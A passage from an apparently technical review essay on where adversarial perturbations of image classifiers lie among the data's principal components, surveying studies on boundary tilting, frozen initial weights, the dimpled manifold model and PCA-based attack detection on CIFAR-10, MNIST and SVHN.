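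They also trained networks on the relabelled CIFAR-10 images described in the first section, using each eigenvector of GSG in turn as the labelling direction. All networks reached 100% training accuracy, but test accuracy fell as the eigenvalue fell. Part of this drop may come from noise that the researchers added to the images before computing the labels, with a variance 0.2 times that of the pixels. An average component outside the first 98 has about half as much variance as this noise, so the noise alone would flip roughly 30% of the labels if the threshold splits the images evenly. On synthetic data with nearly equal variance in all directions, which avoids this problem, the fully connected network did about equally well in every direction, while the other three still did worse where G was small.

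The restriction also seems to reflect how slowly the network learns in its disfavoured directions. When ResNet18 trained on more data, and therefore for more steps, it could fit labels on inputs that varied mostly in those directions. When the number of steps stayed fixed as the dataset grew, it struggled again.

### Neural anisotropy directions

Researchers can measure the architecture's contribution without training data. *Neural Anisotropy Directions* defines an architecture's neural anisotropy directions as perpendicular vectors, ranked by how readily the architecture separates classes along them. The researchers estimate these vectors from the gradient covariance of randomly initialized networks.

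Their basic test places the classes at +1 and −1 along one direction v and adds noise with standard deviation 3 in every other direction. This makes v the lowest principal component in every version of the dataset, and only its orientation changes. With 10,000 training examples, all the tested networks except LeNet reached nearly 100% training accuracy. On new examples, though, DenseNet, a much larger convolutional network, succeeded for only a few choices of v, and logistic regression did better. Removing the pooling layers, which combine neighbouring values, made performance roughly equal across directions.

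The researchers calculated the reason in a simplified linear model of pooling. Pooling filters the input, and the gradient covariance at initialization is diagonal in the Fourier basis, with entries equal to the squared strength of the filter at each frequency. If the filter averages neighbouring pixels, the leading directions of the gradient covariance are smooth patterns. The top principal components of photographs are also smooth patterns, so here the architecture and the data covariance would favour similar directions. Real networks were less regular. The leading directions for ResNet-18 were combs of separate frequencies, and those for DenseNet-121 did not run in order from smooth to fine.

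Two experiments on CIFAR-10 suggest that these directions matter for natural images. In the first, researchers added a faint pattern to every training image that revealed its class. When the pattern lay along the leading directions of ResNet-18, the trained network did badly on ordinary test images, presumably because it had learned little besides the pattern. When the pattern lay along the last directions, the network classified ordinary images almost as well as usual. In the second experiment, they rotated the images so that content along the leading directions moved to the last ones and vice versa. The rotation preserved all the information and every PCA eigenvalue. Networks still fitted the training set almost perfectly, but their test accuracy dropped significantly. Both experiments measure learning and neither attacks a network, but they bear on vulnerability because a network that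 separates classes along a direction must have a slope along it.

### What the labels add

The gradient covariance, averaged over the training inputs, is also called the average gradient outer product. *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* proposes that, for a trained layer with weight matrix W, WᵀW is proportional to the average gradient outer product or to a power of it. This relation is known as the neural feature ansatz. Across 121 tabular classification tasks, the median correlation between the two matrices was above 0.85.

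The effect of the labels is visible after one training step. Suppose the first layer starts at zero, the later layers are fixed, the inputs are centred and the loss is squared error. The step then makes every row of W a multiple of Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, which is proportional to c. Both WᵀW and the average gradient outer product are proportional to ccᵀ, so the network is sensitive along only one direction, which for two equally common classes is the difference between the class means. The data covariance affects this direction only by limiting how large each cᵢ can be.

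Several experiments show the labels at work in fully trained networks:

- On faces from one collection, networks trained to detect a necktie, a smile, rosy cheeks or a five o'clock shadow had different top gradient directions, each highlighting features relevant to its task.
- The researchers put a small star in the corner of photographs of trucks and planes, gold for trucks and black for planes. It covered at most 0.6% of the image, yet the trained network's gradients were concentrated on it.
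- A network trained to detect lipstick was 90.8% accurate, and its gradients were largest around the eyes. Replacing the lips in every test image with one person's lips cost 3.7 points of accuracy. Replacing the eyes cost 27.2 points.

Computing the average gradient outer product requires a trained model, so its use for finding attacks is discussed with the gradient-based methods in a later section. Here it is evidence of what the weights have learned.

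The ansatz has been proved only in special cases. In *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025) show that it holds exactly for linear networks with L layers, with the gradient matrix raised to the power 1/L, if training follows gradient flow and the initial weights of neighbouring layers are suitably matched. With weight decay, it holds in the long run without this matching. For nonlinear networks they give a counterexample, the function max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂) on inputs spread evenly over a square centred on zero. A network with two hidden units can represent this function exactly with W equal to the identity, so WᵀW has no preferred direction, but the function's average squared slope is 0.75 along (1, 1) and 0.25 along (1, −1).

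In the same example, the inputs are spread evenly over a square and have equal variance in every direction, so PCA cannot rank one direction above another, even though the function is three times as sensitive along one diagonal as along the other by this measure. Boix-Adsera and colleagues also construct training problems in which the ansatz's prediction is nearly uncorrelated with the learned weights. Their theorem still holds in those cases, and they use it to explain why the ansatz usually works.

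### A universal perturbation from labelled data

For one kind of dataset, *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) proves a direct connection between the training data and a successful attack on a nonlinear network. The inputs have d dimensions and form k equally likely Gaussian clusters, each with a single label, +1 or −1. The cluster means μⱼ all have length √d and are nearly perpendicular to one another, and the noise has the same standard deviation, at most 1, in every direction. The number of clusters can't be too large for the dimension, and the training set must be big enough to include examples from every cluster.

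The classifier is a two-layer ReLU network of any width, trained by gradient flow with logistic or exponential loss until it fits the training set. Earlier work proved that the weights of such a network converge in direction to a point that satisfies the optimality conditions of a maximum-margin problem. At any such point, each hidden unit's weight vector is a weighted sum of training inputs, as in the span argument, but with no component left over from initialization.

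Frei and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the network classifies new inputs correctly, and that a single vector

z = η Σⱼ yⱼμⱼ, with η > 0,

flips nearly all of them. The attacker subtracts z from inputs labelled +1 and adds it to inputs labelled −1. If each label has at least a constant fraction of the clusters, the length of z is at most a constant times √(d/k), whereas clusters are about √d apart. The direction of z is the same for every network that training could produce.

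A linear classifier with weights (1/d) Σⱼ yⱼμⱼ gives the intuition. Its score at each cluster mean is about 1 in size, and its weight vector has length about √(k/d), so a step of about √(d/k) is enough to change an input's predicted class. Such a small step is enough because the attacker can move along all k cluster directions at once, and each contributes a little to the change in score. Frei and colleagues show that ReLU networks trained by gradient flow share this weakness, even though a more robust network exists for the same data. That network has one hidden unit per cluster, each active only near its own cluster, and changing its prediction takes a perturbation longer than √d/8.

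An attacker can find the direction of z without identifying the clusters. The clusters are equally likely, so (1/k) Σⱼ yⱼμⱼ is the average of yx, which is again the vector c. Anyone with labelled data can estimate c by multiplying each input by its label and averaging the results.

If the means are exactly perpendicular and half the clusters have each label, the covariance matrix has k − 1 equal top eigenvalues of σ² + d/k, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and every other eigenvalue is σ². The vector z lies in the top subspace, but all directions there have the same variance, so PCA does not single out z. With 100 clusters, a random direction in the subspace would typically have a cosine of about 0.1 with z. Relabelling the clusters, with half still in each class, would move z within the subspace and leave the principal components unchanged.

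The theorem's assumptions are far from realistic for photographs. In CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, if a typical coordinate of a cluster mean is about 1 in size, even two clusters with exactly perpendicular means meet the formal condition only when the noise has a standard deviation below about 0.08. The theorem describes what happens as the dimension grows, and its constants give no useful bound for a dataset of this size.

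### Consequences for PCA

The data covariance affects a network's gradients, but PCA leaves out the architecture and the labels, which also determine where those gradients point. For convolutional networks, the eigenvectors of GSG are a more plausible guess at the gradient directions than those of S, and they can be computed from just the data and some untrained networks of the right type. The labels can make one direction matter more than many others with the same variance.

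So the top components may give a reasonable subspace in which to look for sensitive directions, at least for a fully connected network early in training. But span arguments, though exact, rule out almost no directions for large image datasets, and the theorems about covariance describe only the first instant of training. For a standard image network at the end of training, the link between its gradients and the data covariance therefore rests on experiments. The theory also allows large gradients along low-variance components, because training can increase the weights on the examples and the random initial weights fade slowest along those components.

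## What happens in directions where the training data hardly vary?

Suppose the images in a dataset don't vary at all along some unit direction u. Once we subtract the mean, every image x satisfies u·x = 0, so a classifier's accuracy on these images doesn't depend on how it would respond to a change along u. An attacker can still add such a change to any image.

### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, showed how fragile this freedom allows a linear classifier to be. They describe the change as a rotation of the decision boundary, but the algebra is simpler in a later version by Tanay, Andrews and Griffin (2018), in *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations*. Replace the weights w with w′ = w + ku for some number k. For every natural input,

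w′·x = w·x + k(u·x) = w·x,

so every score and every prediction stays the same. The distance from x to the boundary, however, is now |w·x|/‖w′‖. If u is perpendicular to w, then ‖w′‖ = √(‖w‖² + k²), which grows without limit as k grows. With ‖w‖ = 1, an input with a score of 1 starts at distance 1 from the boundary. Setting k = 10 cuts the distance to 0.10, and k = 100 cuts it to 0.01.

If the data vary a little along u, tilting the boundary lowers accuracy slightly. Tanay and Griffin work out the case of Gaussian data with variance 1 in one direction and one millionth in another. Increasing the weight vector's tilt towards the low-variance direction from 9 to 81 degrees changes only 0.2% of the predictions, but brings a typical input about six times closer to the boundary. By the same formula, tilting an untilted boundary until inputs are a hundred times closer would change about 3% of the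 predictions.

Tanay and colleagues tested the idea on real images, starting with a linear classifier that separates threes from sevens in MNIST. They tilted its boundary along the last principal component, the direction in which the training data vary least. The further they tilted it, the smaller the perturbations needed to fool the classifier became, while the error rate stayed at 2.0%. They then altered the first layer of a network trained on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, so that it responded strongly to low-variance components. The original and altered networks both classified 92.0% of test images correctly, but the median L2 norm of a successful perturbation fell from 1.5 to 0.067.

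Training can also produce this kind of weakness. On CIFAR-10, altering 0.1% of the training images made a convolutional network depend on a faint signal within the lowest-variance components, which together held 0.5% of the variance. Altering only 0.01% of the images had a much weaker effect. Such a faint signal in so few images would barely change the principal components.

### What the data leave open

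The SVHN images, their labels and the accuracy of both networks are not enough to tell which network is the fragile one, so the data and the accuracy together don't determine how vulnerable a classifier is. Tanay and Griffin (2018), in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, point out that adversarial examples challenge a common belief that good generalization and robustness to small perturbations go together. Tilting is one way a classifier can generalize well without being robust. PCA identifies the directions in which a classifier can tilt with little loss of accuracy, but not whether a given classifier is tilted, how far, or along which of those directions.

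Tanay and colleagues conclude that low-variance components are sufficient for adversarial vulnerabilities to exist. This is true in the sense that someone can build a vulnerable classifier for any dataset with such components. But they built theirs on purpose, and one could object that ordinary training would never produce it. The claim about low-variance components therefore needs evidence from classifiers that ordinary training does produce.

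Tanay and Griffin trained linear support vector machines to separate MNIST threes from sevens at seven levels of regularization. The weight vector was about 4 degrees from the difference between the class means with the strongest regularization and about 83 degrees from it with the weakest, where much smaller perturbations were enough to change the classification. Test error was lowest at an intermediate level. They also divided the directions perpendicular to the class-mean difference into 27 groups, ordered by variance. As regularization weakened, the weights moved first into high-variance groups and then into low-variance ones.

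The weights never moved into the last five groups, in which the images don't vary at all. Tanay and Griffin explain that a classifier can only overfit along a direction in which the training data differ. The weight vector of a support vector machine is also a weighted sum of training inputs, so it can't have a component in a direction where every input's component is zero. For these classifiers, the low-component claim therefore holds only for directions with small but nonzero variance, and only when regularization is weak.

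Preprocessing can have an even larger effect. Whitening rescales every principal component to the same variance, so a penalty on large weights no longer discourages using components that originally had very little. After whitening, the classifier had a test error of 1.5% on ordinary digits, slightly better than without it, but perturbations of around 10⁻¹⁸ in the original pixels could change its predictions. The classifier relied on components whose only variance came from rounding errors. Random noise would break it too.

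*Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training removes the decision boundary's tilt along low-variance directions. If so, a network trained normally and one trained adversarially on the same images would be vulnerable in different directions, even though the images' principal components are the same for both.

### Weights that training never changes

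Unlike support vector machines, neural networks start with random weights, which have components in every direction. Melamed and colleagues analyzed these components for data that lie in a subspace of dimension d − ℓ within a d-dimensional input space. Their network has one hidden layer of m ReLU units. The output weights stay fixed at ±1/√m, and the first-layer weights start as independent Gaussians with variance 1/d. By the span argument, training never changes the component of the first-layer weights orthogonal to the subspace.

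At an input x in the subspace, suppose k units are active (k no longer stands for the amount of tilt). The input gradient is the sum of the active units' weight vectors, each multiplied by its output weight. Outside the subspace, this is a sum of k untouched Gaussian vectors with ℓ coordinates each, so its expected squared length is kℓ/(md). Melamed and colleagues prove that the part of the gradient outside the subspace has length at least

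√(kℓ/2md)

with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16). The labels play almost no part in this. They can affect which units are active, but not the frozen weights.

Suppose CIFAR-10 lay exactly in the span of its first 98 components, so that ℓ = 2,974, and half the units were active. The bound would be 0.49 and the typical length about 0.70. The average slope along any single direction outside the subspace would be only about 0.013, no larger than before training. The gradient would be long because there are almost 3,000 such directions, and an attacker could move along all of them at once.

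Melamed and colleagues also construct a successful attack. They add the frozen parts of the weights of all units with negative output weights and subtract those of all units with positive output weights. Moving an input along the resulting vector raises the activity of the units with negative output weights without raising that of the others, so the score falls. Moving the input the opposite way raises the score. The same vector works for every input in the subspace, and only the necessary length varies, so the perturbation is universal except for its sign and size.

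The proof requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1) log(m²d), which limits the network in the CIFAR-10 example to eight hidden units. Melamed and colleagues call this requirement a technical limitation of their proof. In their experiments on small synthetic datasets, wider and deeper networks had the same kind of vulnerability.

PCA finds the vulnerable subspace exactly in this setting, because the components with zero variance span it. But these components all have the same eigenvalue, so PCA can't identify the attack direction within the subspace. That direction depends on the random initial weights. If we train the network twice from different initial weights, the two attack directions will typically have a cosine of about 1/√ℓ, or 0.018 in the CIFAR-10 example. Even if the whole gradient lay in the subspace, a random direction within it would be only 1.6% more effective than a random direction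 in the full input space, because the subspace contains nearly all the dimensions.

Smaller initial weights and L2 regularization both reduce the effect without changing the data. If the initial weights have standard deviation β, the gradient outside the subspace is at most β√(2kℓ/m), again with high probability. Lowering β from the standard 1/√d to 1/(d√2) reduces the gradient to at most 1/√d, so an attack must be roughly as long as the input. L2 regularization works more gradually. With learning rate η and penalty λ, each step multiplies the frozen weights by 1 − ηλ, and the data do not counteract this shrinkage. For d = 3,072, η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, it takes about 87,000 steps to reach the same bound.

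Melamed and colleagues tested the first change on MNIST digits projected onto 32 principal components. Starting with smaller first-layer weights made a three-layer network harder to attack, both outside the 32-dimensional subspace and without restrictions. It had almost no effect on attacks within the subspace.

Real images have some variance along nearly every component, so the initial weights along low-variance components fade slowly instead of staying fixed. We might therefore expect a weaker version of the same effect on real images, especially after short training with little regularization.

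### Codimension

The number ℓ is a codimension, the dimension of the input space minus that of the data. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, argue that high codimension is a key reason adversarial examples are so common. They trained networks to separate two concentric circles, with radii 1 and 3, and then added input dimensions in which the data were always zero. The networks became steadily easier to attack as the codimension rose, even though the distance between the classes stayed the same.

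They also measured how close the perturbations were to perpendicular to the circle at the attacked point. The last column of this table gives the corresponding chance level, calculated for random directions.

| Codimension | Perturbations within 10° of perpendicular | Random directions within 10° of perpendicular |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | over 99.9% |

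With few extra dimensions, the perturbations clearly tended to be perpendicular to the data. At codimension 500, they were perpendicular slightly less often than random directions would be. The experiment supports the claim that added dimensions make networks more fragile, but in high dimensions the angles alone don't show that attacks favour directions that lead away from the data.

The type of classifier also matters. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the label of the closest training point. If z is perpendicular to the subspace that contains the data, then for every training point xᵢ

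‖x + z − xᵢ‖² = ‖x − xᵢ‖² + ‖z‖².

If a perturbation moves a point in a direction in which the training data don't vary, the point's squared distance to every training point grows by the same amount. The closest training point stays the closest, so a nearest-neighbour classifier gives the same label. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell found that such a classifier correctly labelled essentially all the adversarial examples that had fooled the networks on the circles, at every codimension, even though it had the same training data and therefore the same directions in which the data don't vary. On MNIST it also resisted many attacks designed for networks, but an attack designed for nearest neighbours did fool it.

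Adversarial training doesn't fully solve the problem, because it trains the network only on the regions around individual training points. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell consider a flat two-dimensional sheet in d-dimensional space, with training points on a grid just dense enough that balls of a given radius around them cover the sheet. These balls fill at most π/d of the region within that radius of the sheet, which is about 3% in 100 dimensions. In experiments with two parallel sheets, networks trained against perturbations of length up to 1 still failed against shorter ones, and did worse as the number of dimensions perpendicular to the sheets rose.

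### The dimpled manifold model

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) proposes an account of how training brings the boundary so close to the data. It assumes that natural images lie on or near a manifold, a possibly curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the input space. In the first phase of training, the decision boundary moves quickly towards this surface until the two nearly coincide. In the second, slower phase, the boundary develops shallow dimples that put each training image on the correct side.

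The first phase happens because a boundary well above the surface misclassifies examples of only one class, and correcting these errors pulls the boundary down. A boundary below the surface moves up for the same reason. The network can then separate neighbouring images of different classes with shallow dimples, provided its output changes steeply perpendicular to the surface. This steep slope makes training easier, but it also means that a short perpendicular step changes the label.

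Shamir and colleagues could watch both phases directly in two and three dimensions. For a ResNet50 on CIFAR-10, they found that the average distance from test images to the boundary fell rapidly during the first few passes through the data, then fluctuated without falling further. This fits the model but doesn't show which direction the boundary approached from.

To test the direction, they approximated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the image from them. Changing each number slightly gives the directions along the manifold at that image. They measured how much of an ordinary perturbation lay along the manifold, and how much longer an attack had to be if restricted to those directions. The table shows approximate shares of squared length, calculated from their average length ratios, and the values expected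 for a random subspace of the same dimension.

| Dataset | Manifold and input dimensions | Share along manifold (chance) | Length of attack restricted to manifold, relative to unrestricted (chance) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 16 of 784 | 7.4% (2.0%) | 3.6 times (7.0) |
| CIFAR-10, two classes | 128 of 3,072 | 3.2% (4.2%) | 6.2 times (4.9) |
| ImageNet, two classes | 3,584 of 150,528 | 3.3% (2.4%) | 5.7 times (6.5) |

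The perturbations were nearly perpendicular to the manifold in all three datasets, but a random direction would be too. They were closer to perpendicular than chance predicts only on CIFAR-10, and only slightly. On MNIST they lay more along the manifold than random directions would. The restricted attacks were several times longer mainly because the attacker had few directions to choose from.

The autoencoders were also inaccurate on the scale of an attack. The average CIFAR-10 reconstruction was 7.9 away from the original image in L2 norm, whereas an unrestricted attack needed a step of only about 0.3. The directions they found still seem meaningful. Perturbations along the manifold looked like changes towards the target class, such as turning the grass around a plane blue to make it resemble a ship at sea, while those off the manifold looked like noise.

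The model also gives another explanation for the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues in which a network learned from mislabelled adversarial images. In this account, each image has moved just across the first network's boundary and has that side's label. The second network therefore learns a boundary in nearly the same place and classifies the original images correctly. Shamir and colleagues support this with a diagram but don't measure the second network's boundary.

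They describe one major open problem, which is why perturbations made for one network often fool others with different architectures, initial weights and training examples. This is hard to explain by leftover initial weights alone, because those would give independently trained networks unrelated weak directions. Something the networks share, such as the data, the labels or similar architectures, probably helps determine these directions.

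### Curved data

PCA describes data by a flat subspace, which can approximate a curved manifold poorly. Each of the concentric circles, for example, is one-dimensional, but PCA needs two components of equal variance to describe it. Moving directly towards or away from the centre leaves the circle but stays within the top two components. When the codimension is 1, these components span the whole input space, so every perturbation lies within them, even though 88% of perturbations are nearly perpendicular to the data. An analyst who looked for off-manifold attacks only among the low-variance components would miss all of these nearly perpendicular perturbations.

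The mismatch can be much larger. Suppose a set of black images each contain one white pixel, which can be at any of D positions along a line. The pixel's position alone describes each image completely. But the covariance matrix has D − 1 equal eigenvalues, and the only direction without variance is the one that brightens all pixels equally. Judged by PCA, the data would seem to fill almost the whole space. Objects in photographs also vary in position, rotation and size, so we should expect some of the same effect there. Shamir and colleagues' autoencoder describes an MNIST digit approximately with 16 numbers, whereas PCA needs 86 components to cover 90% of the variance.

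PCA can also make the opposite mistake of placing ordinary variation among the low components. A texture that appears in one photograph in a thousand may end up there because it adds little to the total variance. But in the photographs that contain it, changes in that texture are normal and may even help identify the correct label.

The main step in Melamed and colleagues' proof also fails when the data lie on a curved manifold. Training leaves the weights unchanged only in directions perpendicular to every training input, and the white-pixel images have no such direction unless we subtract the mean. Melamed and colleagues leave open the question of when networks trained on a curved manifold have small adversarial perturbations perpendicular to it.

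## Where do measured adversarial perturbations lie among the principal components?

Theory allows large gradients along high-variance components, low-variance components or both, so we need measurements on real networks. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) made one of the earliest in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, and reported that adversarial images "abnormally emphasize" the low-ranked components of the training set.

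Hendrycks and Gimpel whitened each image so that an ordinary image's coefficients were similar in size. The coefficients on the later principal components varied more in adversarial images than in ordinary ones, and they could detect attacks from that variance alone.

### Why attacks show up in the low components

A perturbation can stand out in the low components without favouring them. Suppose it is unrelated to the image and has the same variance s² along every component. The variance along component i then rises from λᵢ to λᵢ + s², which is a factor of

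1 + s²/λᵢ.

The smaller λᵢ is, the more the perturbation stands out. *Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Detection* (2022) uses an argument of this kind to justify a detector that uses only the lowest components. In CIFAR-10, the high components have on average 270 times the variance of the low ones. If s² is a tenth of the smaller variance, the perturbation adds 10% to the variance of a low component and 0.04% to that of a high one. Random noise would have the same effect, so the whitening result shows where a perturbation is easiest to notice, which may not be where most of it lies.

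Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, repeated the test on MNIST. They attacked a network on every test image, looking for the nearest adversarial example in L2 norm, and averaged the absolute coefficients along each of the 784 components. Adversarial and ordinary images did not differ on the early components but differed greatly on the later ones, as Hendrycks and Gimpel had found.

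Carlini and Wagner then traced the difference to the border of the images. MNIST digits sit in the middle of the frame, so the pixels around the edge are zero in almost every image, and the last components consist mostly of those pixels. The last 74 components together hold less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance. An attack that brightens a border pixel even slightly therefore produces a coefficient on these components that no ordinary digit has. Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference on CIFAR-10, where photographs fill the frame.

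The size of the perturbation probably matters too. One of Hendrycks and Gimpel's attacks takes a single step that moves every pixel by 10, presumably on the usual scale of 0 to 255. On an image of CIFAR-10's size, that is an L2 norm of about 2.2. Carlini and Wagner's attack on an undefended CIFAR-10 network needed an average L2 norm of only 0.17. The larger perturbation has more than 150 times the variance, so it could be obvious in low-variance components where the smaller one is hidden by the natural variation.

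Jere, Herbig and colleagues (2020), in *Principal Component Properties of Adversarial Samples*, also detect attacks with PCA, but they compute the components from a single image. They treat each of its 224 rows of pixels as a data point, so the components describe patterns that recur from row to row. They then rebuild the image from its first component, its first two, and so on. They record how many components it takes before the network's prediction stops changing, and the network's confidence at that point.

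Across three ImageNet networks and three attacks, detectors trained on these two numbers for one network and one attack recognized adversarial images from other networks and attacks with an average accuracy of 93.36%. This is useful for detection, but it isn't evidence about the components of the training set, because two photographs from the same dataset have different row components and the method needs the network's predictions at every step.

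### How the perturbation divides among the components

The most detailed measurement is in *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*, a dissertation by Mouton. It covers twelve convolutional networks, three for each of four tasks: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-10 with augmented training images, SVHN, and CINIC-10 (another set of small colour photographs). For each task, Mouton took the networks with the best, median and worst test accuracy from a public collection.

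For each network, Mouton found the nearest point on the decision boundary for 10,000 images, using a version of DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly applies the first-order formula and takes a small step. The difference between the boundary point and the image is the perturbation. If βᵢⱼ is the coefficient of image i's perturbation along component j, and mᵢ is the largest absolute coefficient for that image, then component j's share is

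shareⱼ = Σᵢ (|βᵢⱼ| / mᵢ) / Σⱼ Σᵢ (|βᵢⱼ| / mᵢ).

The top components received less than about 1% of the perturbation in every case. The low components together received 40% to 80%, depending on the network and task, and the middle ones received nearly all the rest. The middle components had the largest individual shares, and a few of them received much more than their neighbours.

To interpret these shares, we need to know how many components are in each group, because a random direction would divide its length in proportion to those numbers. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) reports that the first 16 components of CIFAR-10 hold about 72% of the variance, and everything after the first 512 holds about 2%. The top group therefore has about 15 components. The low group begins at the 99% mark, which probably falls between components 600 and 1,000.

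| Group | Share of variance | Share of CIFAR-10's components (chance level) | Measured share of perturbation, all four tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top | 70% | about 0.5% | under about 1% |
| Middle | 29% | about 20–30% | about 20–60% |
| Low | 1% | about 70–80% | 40–80% |

Mouton concludes that perturbations do not lie along the top components. That is correct, but a random direction would not lie along them either. The share expected by chance is 0.5%, so the reported share of "under about 1%" could be above or below chance. The result does rule out the stronger claim that most of the perturbation lies in the top group.

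It also counts against the low-component claim, even though the low group's total is large. On average, a middle component receives more of the perturbation than a low one, and the top group is too small to affect the overall average much, so the low components must receive less on average than they would from a random direction. The middle components receive more than they would by chance, which neither claim predicts.

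This measure probably understates the preference, because Mouton adds up absolute coefficients, whereas an L2 budget limits the sum of their squares. Suppose the middle group has 750 components and the low group 2,300, each group receives half of the absolute total, and the coefficients within a group are about equal. Each middle coefficient is then about three times as large as each low one, so the middle group holds about 75% of the sum of squares.

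Dividing by mᵢ has a similar effect. A perturbation with one coefficient of 1 and 3,071 coefficients of 0.01 adds about 32 to the total, while one with a largest coefficient of 1 and the rest around 0.3 adds about 920. The average therefore mostly reflects perturbations that spread over many components.

The distribution varied somewhat by task. On SVHN, perturbations for two of the three networks peaked earlier in the ranking, but the middle group had a smaller share than on the other datasets. That share may be smaller because SVHN's variance is more concentrated, which would leave fewer components in the middle group. Within each task, the three networks had similar distributions, although the least accurate network differed slightly in three of the four tasks.

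Mouton suggests that this similarity helps explain why a perturbation made for one network often fools another. It is at most part of the explanation, because the measure ignores signs and averages over images before comparing networks. Two perturbations with identical absolute coefficients but unrelated signs would have identical shares and be almost perpendicular. Explaining transfer would require comparing the perturbations themselves.

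Mouton also uses the measurement to assess the idea that perturbations point towards the average image of another class. Mouton expects such a direction to lie mainly along high-variance components. If that is right, perturbations pointing that way would give the top group a share far above 1%, so the measurement is good evidence against the idea whatever the exact chance level.

The evidence that perturbations leave the data manifold is weaker because it depends on treating the top components as the manifold, even though the middle components still hold 29% of the variance. A perturbation along the fiftieth component of CIFAR-10, for example, changes an image along a direction in which ordinary photographs also differ.

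### Attacks confined to part of the spectrum

A perturbation's shares depend on how many components each group has. Confining attacks to equally large groups avoids this problem. For a subspace with orthonormal basis V, the first-order distance to the boundary is

|f(x)| / ‖Vᵀ∇f(x)‖,

so a short distance means that a large part of the gradient lies in the subspace.

In *Input margins can predict generalization too*, Mouton, Theunissen and Davel (2023) measured these distances in blocks of ten consecutive components for networks trained on CINIC-10. The average distance fell rapidly after the first few blocks. A network was therefore easier to attack along ten middle components than along the ten with the most variance, even though the attacker had the same number of directions in both cases. Mouton and colleagues conclude that modern networks are vulnerable partly because of nearby decision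 boundaries in components 100 to 1,000.

After component 1,000 the average distance rose again. The boundary may be further away along those components, or the search may have missed it, because it could not easily reach the boundary there without pushing pixels outside their permitted range.

Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, used larger subspaces. They computed a separate covariance matrix for each class, so their method uses labels, and allowed the attacker to move an image only along the top or bottom eigenvectors for its class. The attacker used the network's gradients to choose a direction within that subspace and had a fixed L2 budget. These are the results for a network trained normally on CIFAR-10:

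| Directions available to the attacker | Accuracy under attack |
| --- | --- |
| No attack | 92.14% |
| Last 500 eigenvectors | 22% |
| First 500 eigenvectors | 12% |
| All 3,072 dimensions | 5.27% |

Xiao and colleagues treat attacks along the top eigenvectors as staying on the data manifold and conclude that these attacks are more powerful than those that leave it. Their top group is broader than Mouton's, which may explain why the two results seem to conflict. The first 500 components of CIFAR-10 hold about 98% of the variance, so Xiao and colleagues' top group combines Mouton's top group with most of the middle one. Components 16 to 500 could account for all the extra strength of the attacks, so both studies are consistent with a network that is most sensitive along middle components.

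Moving images along the last 500 eigenvectors reduced accuracy from 92% to 22%, even though real photographs hardly differ in these directions. According to *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, the last 1,024 components of CIFAR-10 together hold just 0.02% of the variance. The drop in accuracy supports a limited form of the low-component claim, because it shows that networks are vulnerable along these components but not that they are most vulnerable there. If the gradient pointed in a random direction, any 500 dimensions would contain about 40% of its length, and an attacker confined to them would need a step about 2.5 times as long. The plotted comparison doesn't include random subspaces, so we can't tell whether the last 500 eigenvectors are better or worse for an attacker than 500 random dimensions.

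The results for adversarially trained networks are less reliable. Xiao and colleagues report accuracies of 58.74% and 66.43% under attacks confined to 1,000 eigenvectors. In one sentence they attribute the lower accuracy to the bottom eigenvectors, but in the heading above it they describe attacks along the top ones as more successful. Both accuracies are also below the 73.22% they report under an unrestricted attack. With the same budget, an unrestricted attack should reduce accuracy at least as much as a restricted one, because it can use all the same perturbations. Perhaps the budgets differed, or the unrestricted attack was poorly optimized.

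Xiao and colleagues also present a theory for Gaussian data, in which unrestricted attacks concentrate on the directions with the least variance. The attacker there maximizes the negative log-likelihood, which for data with mean μ and covariance Σ is, up to a constant,

½(x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ).

Moving an input by t along an eigenvector with variance λ adds t²/2λ to this loss on average, so a step of a given size raises the loss most along the lowest-variance direction, and the loss becomes infinite along a direction with no variance. But the loss measures how unlikely the input is, not whether the classifier gets it wrong. The classifier outputs sign(μᵀΣ⁻¹x), so if μ has no component along the lowest-variance eigenvector, moving in that direction raises the loss without changing the label. The theory therefore doesn't show that successful attacks use low-variance components.

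A detector that examines only the last components should fail if the attacker doesn't change them, so Carlini and Wagner confined their MNIST attacks to the first k components. The resulting images fooled the network without triggering the detector. They also attacked 26 fully connected networks that received only the first k components as input, with k between 9 and 784. The network that was hardest to attack used 25 components and required perturbations nearly three times as long as those required by the network that used all 784. For a fixed network with a random gradient, confining the attacker to 25 of 784 dimensions would multiply the required length by 5.6.

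This comparison is rough, because each of the 26 networks had learned to rely on the components it received. Carlini and Wagner instead trained a convolutional network on images projected onto the top components, and it was no harder to attack than one trained on the original images. Successful attacks therefore exist within the top components of MNIST, even if an unrestricted attacker would usually choose other directions.

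### The images a network classifies confidently

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) compares a different set of directions with the principal components. It defines a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of inputs the network assigns to that class with high confidence, usually above 90%. For a standard network, most of these inputs look like noise to a person.

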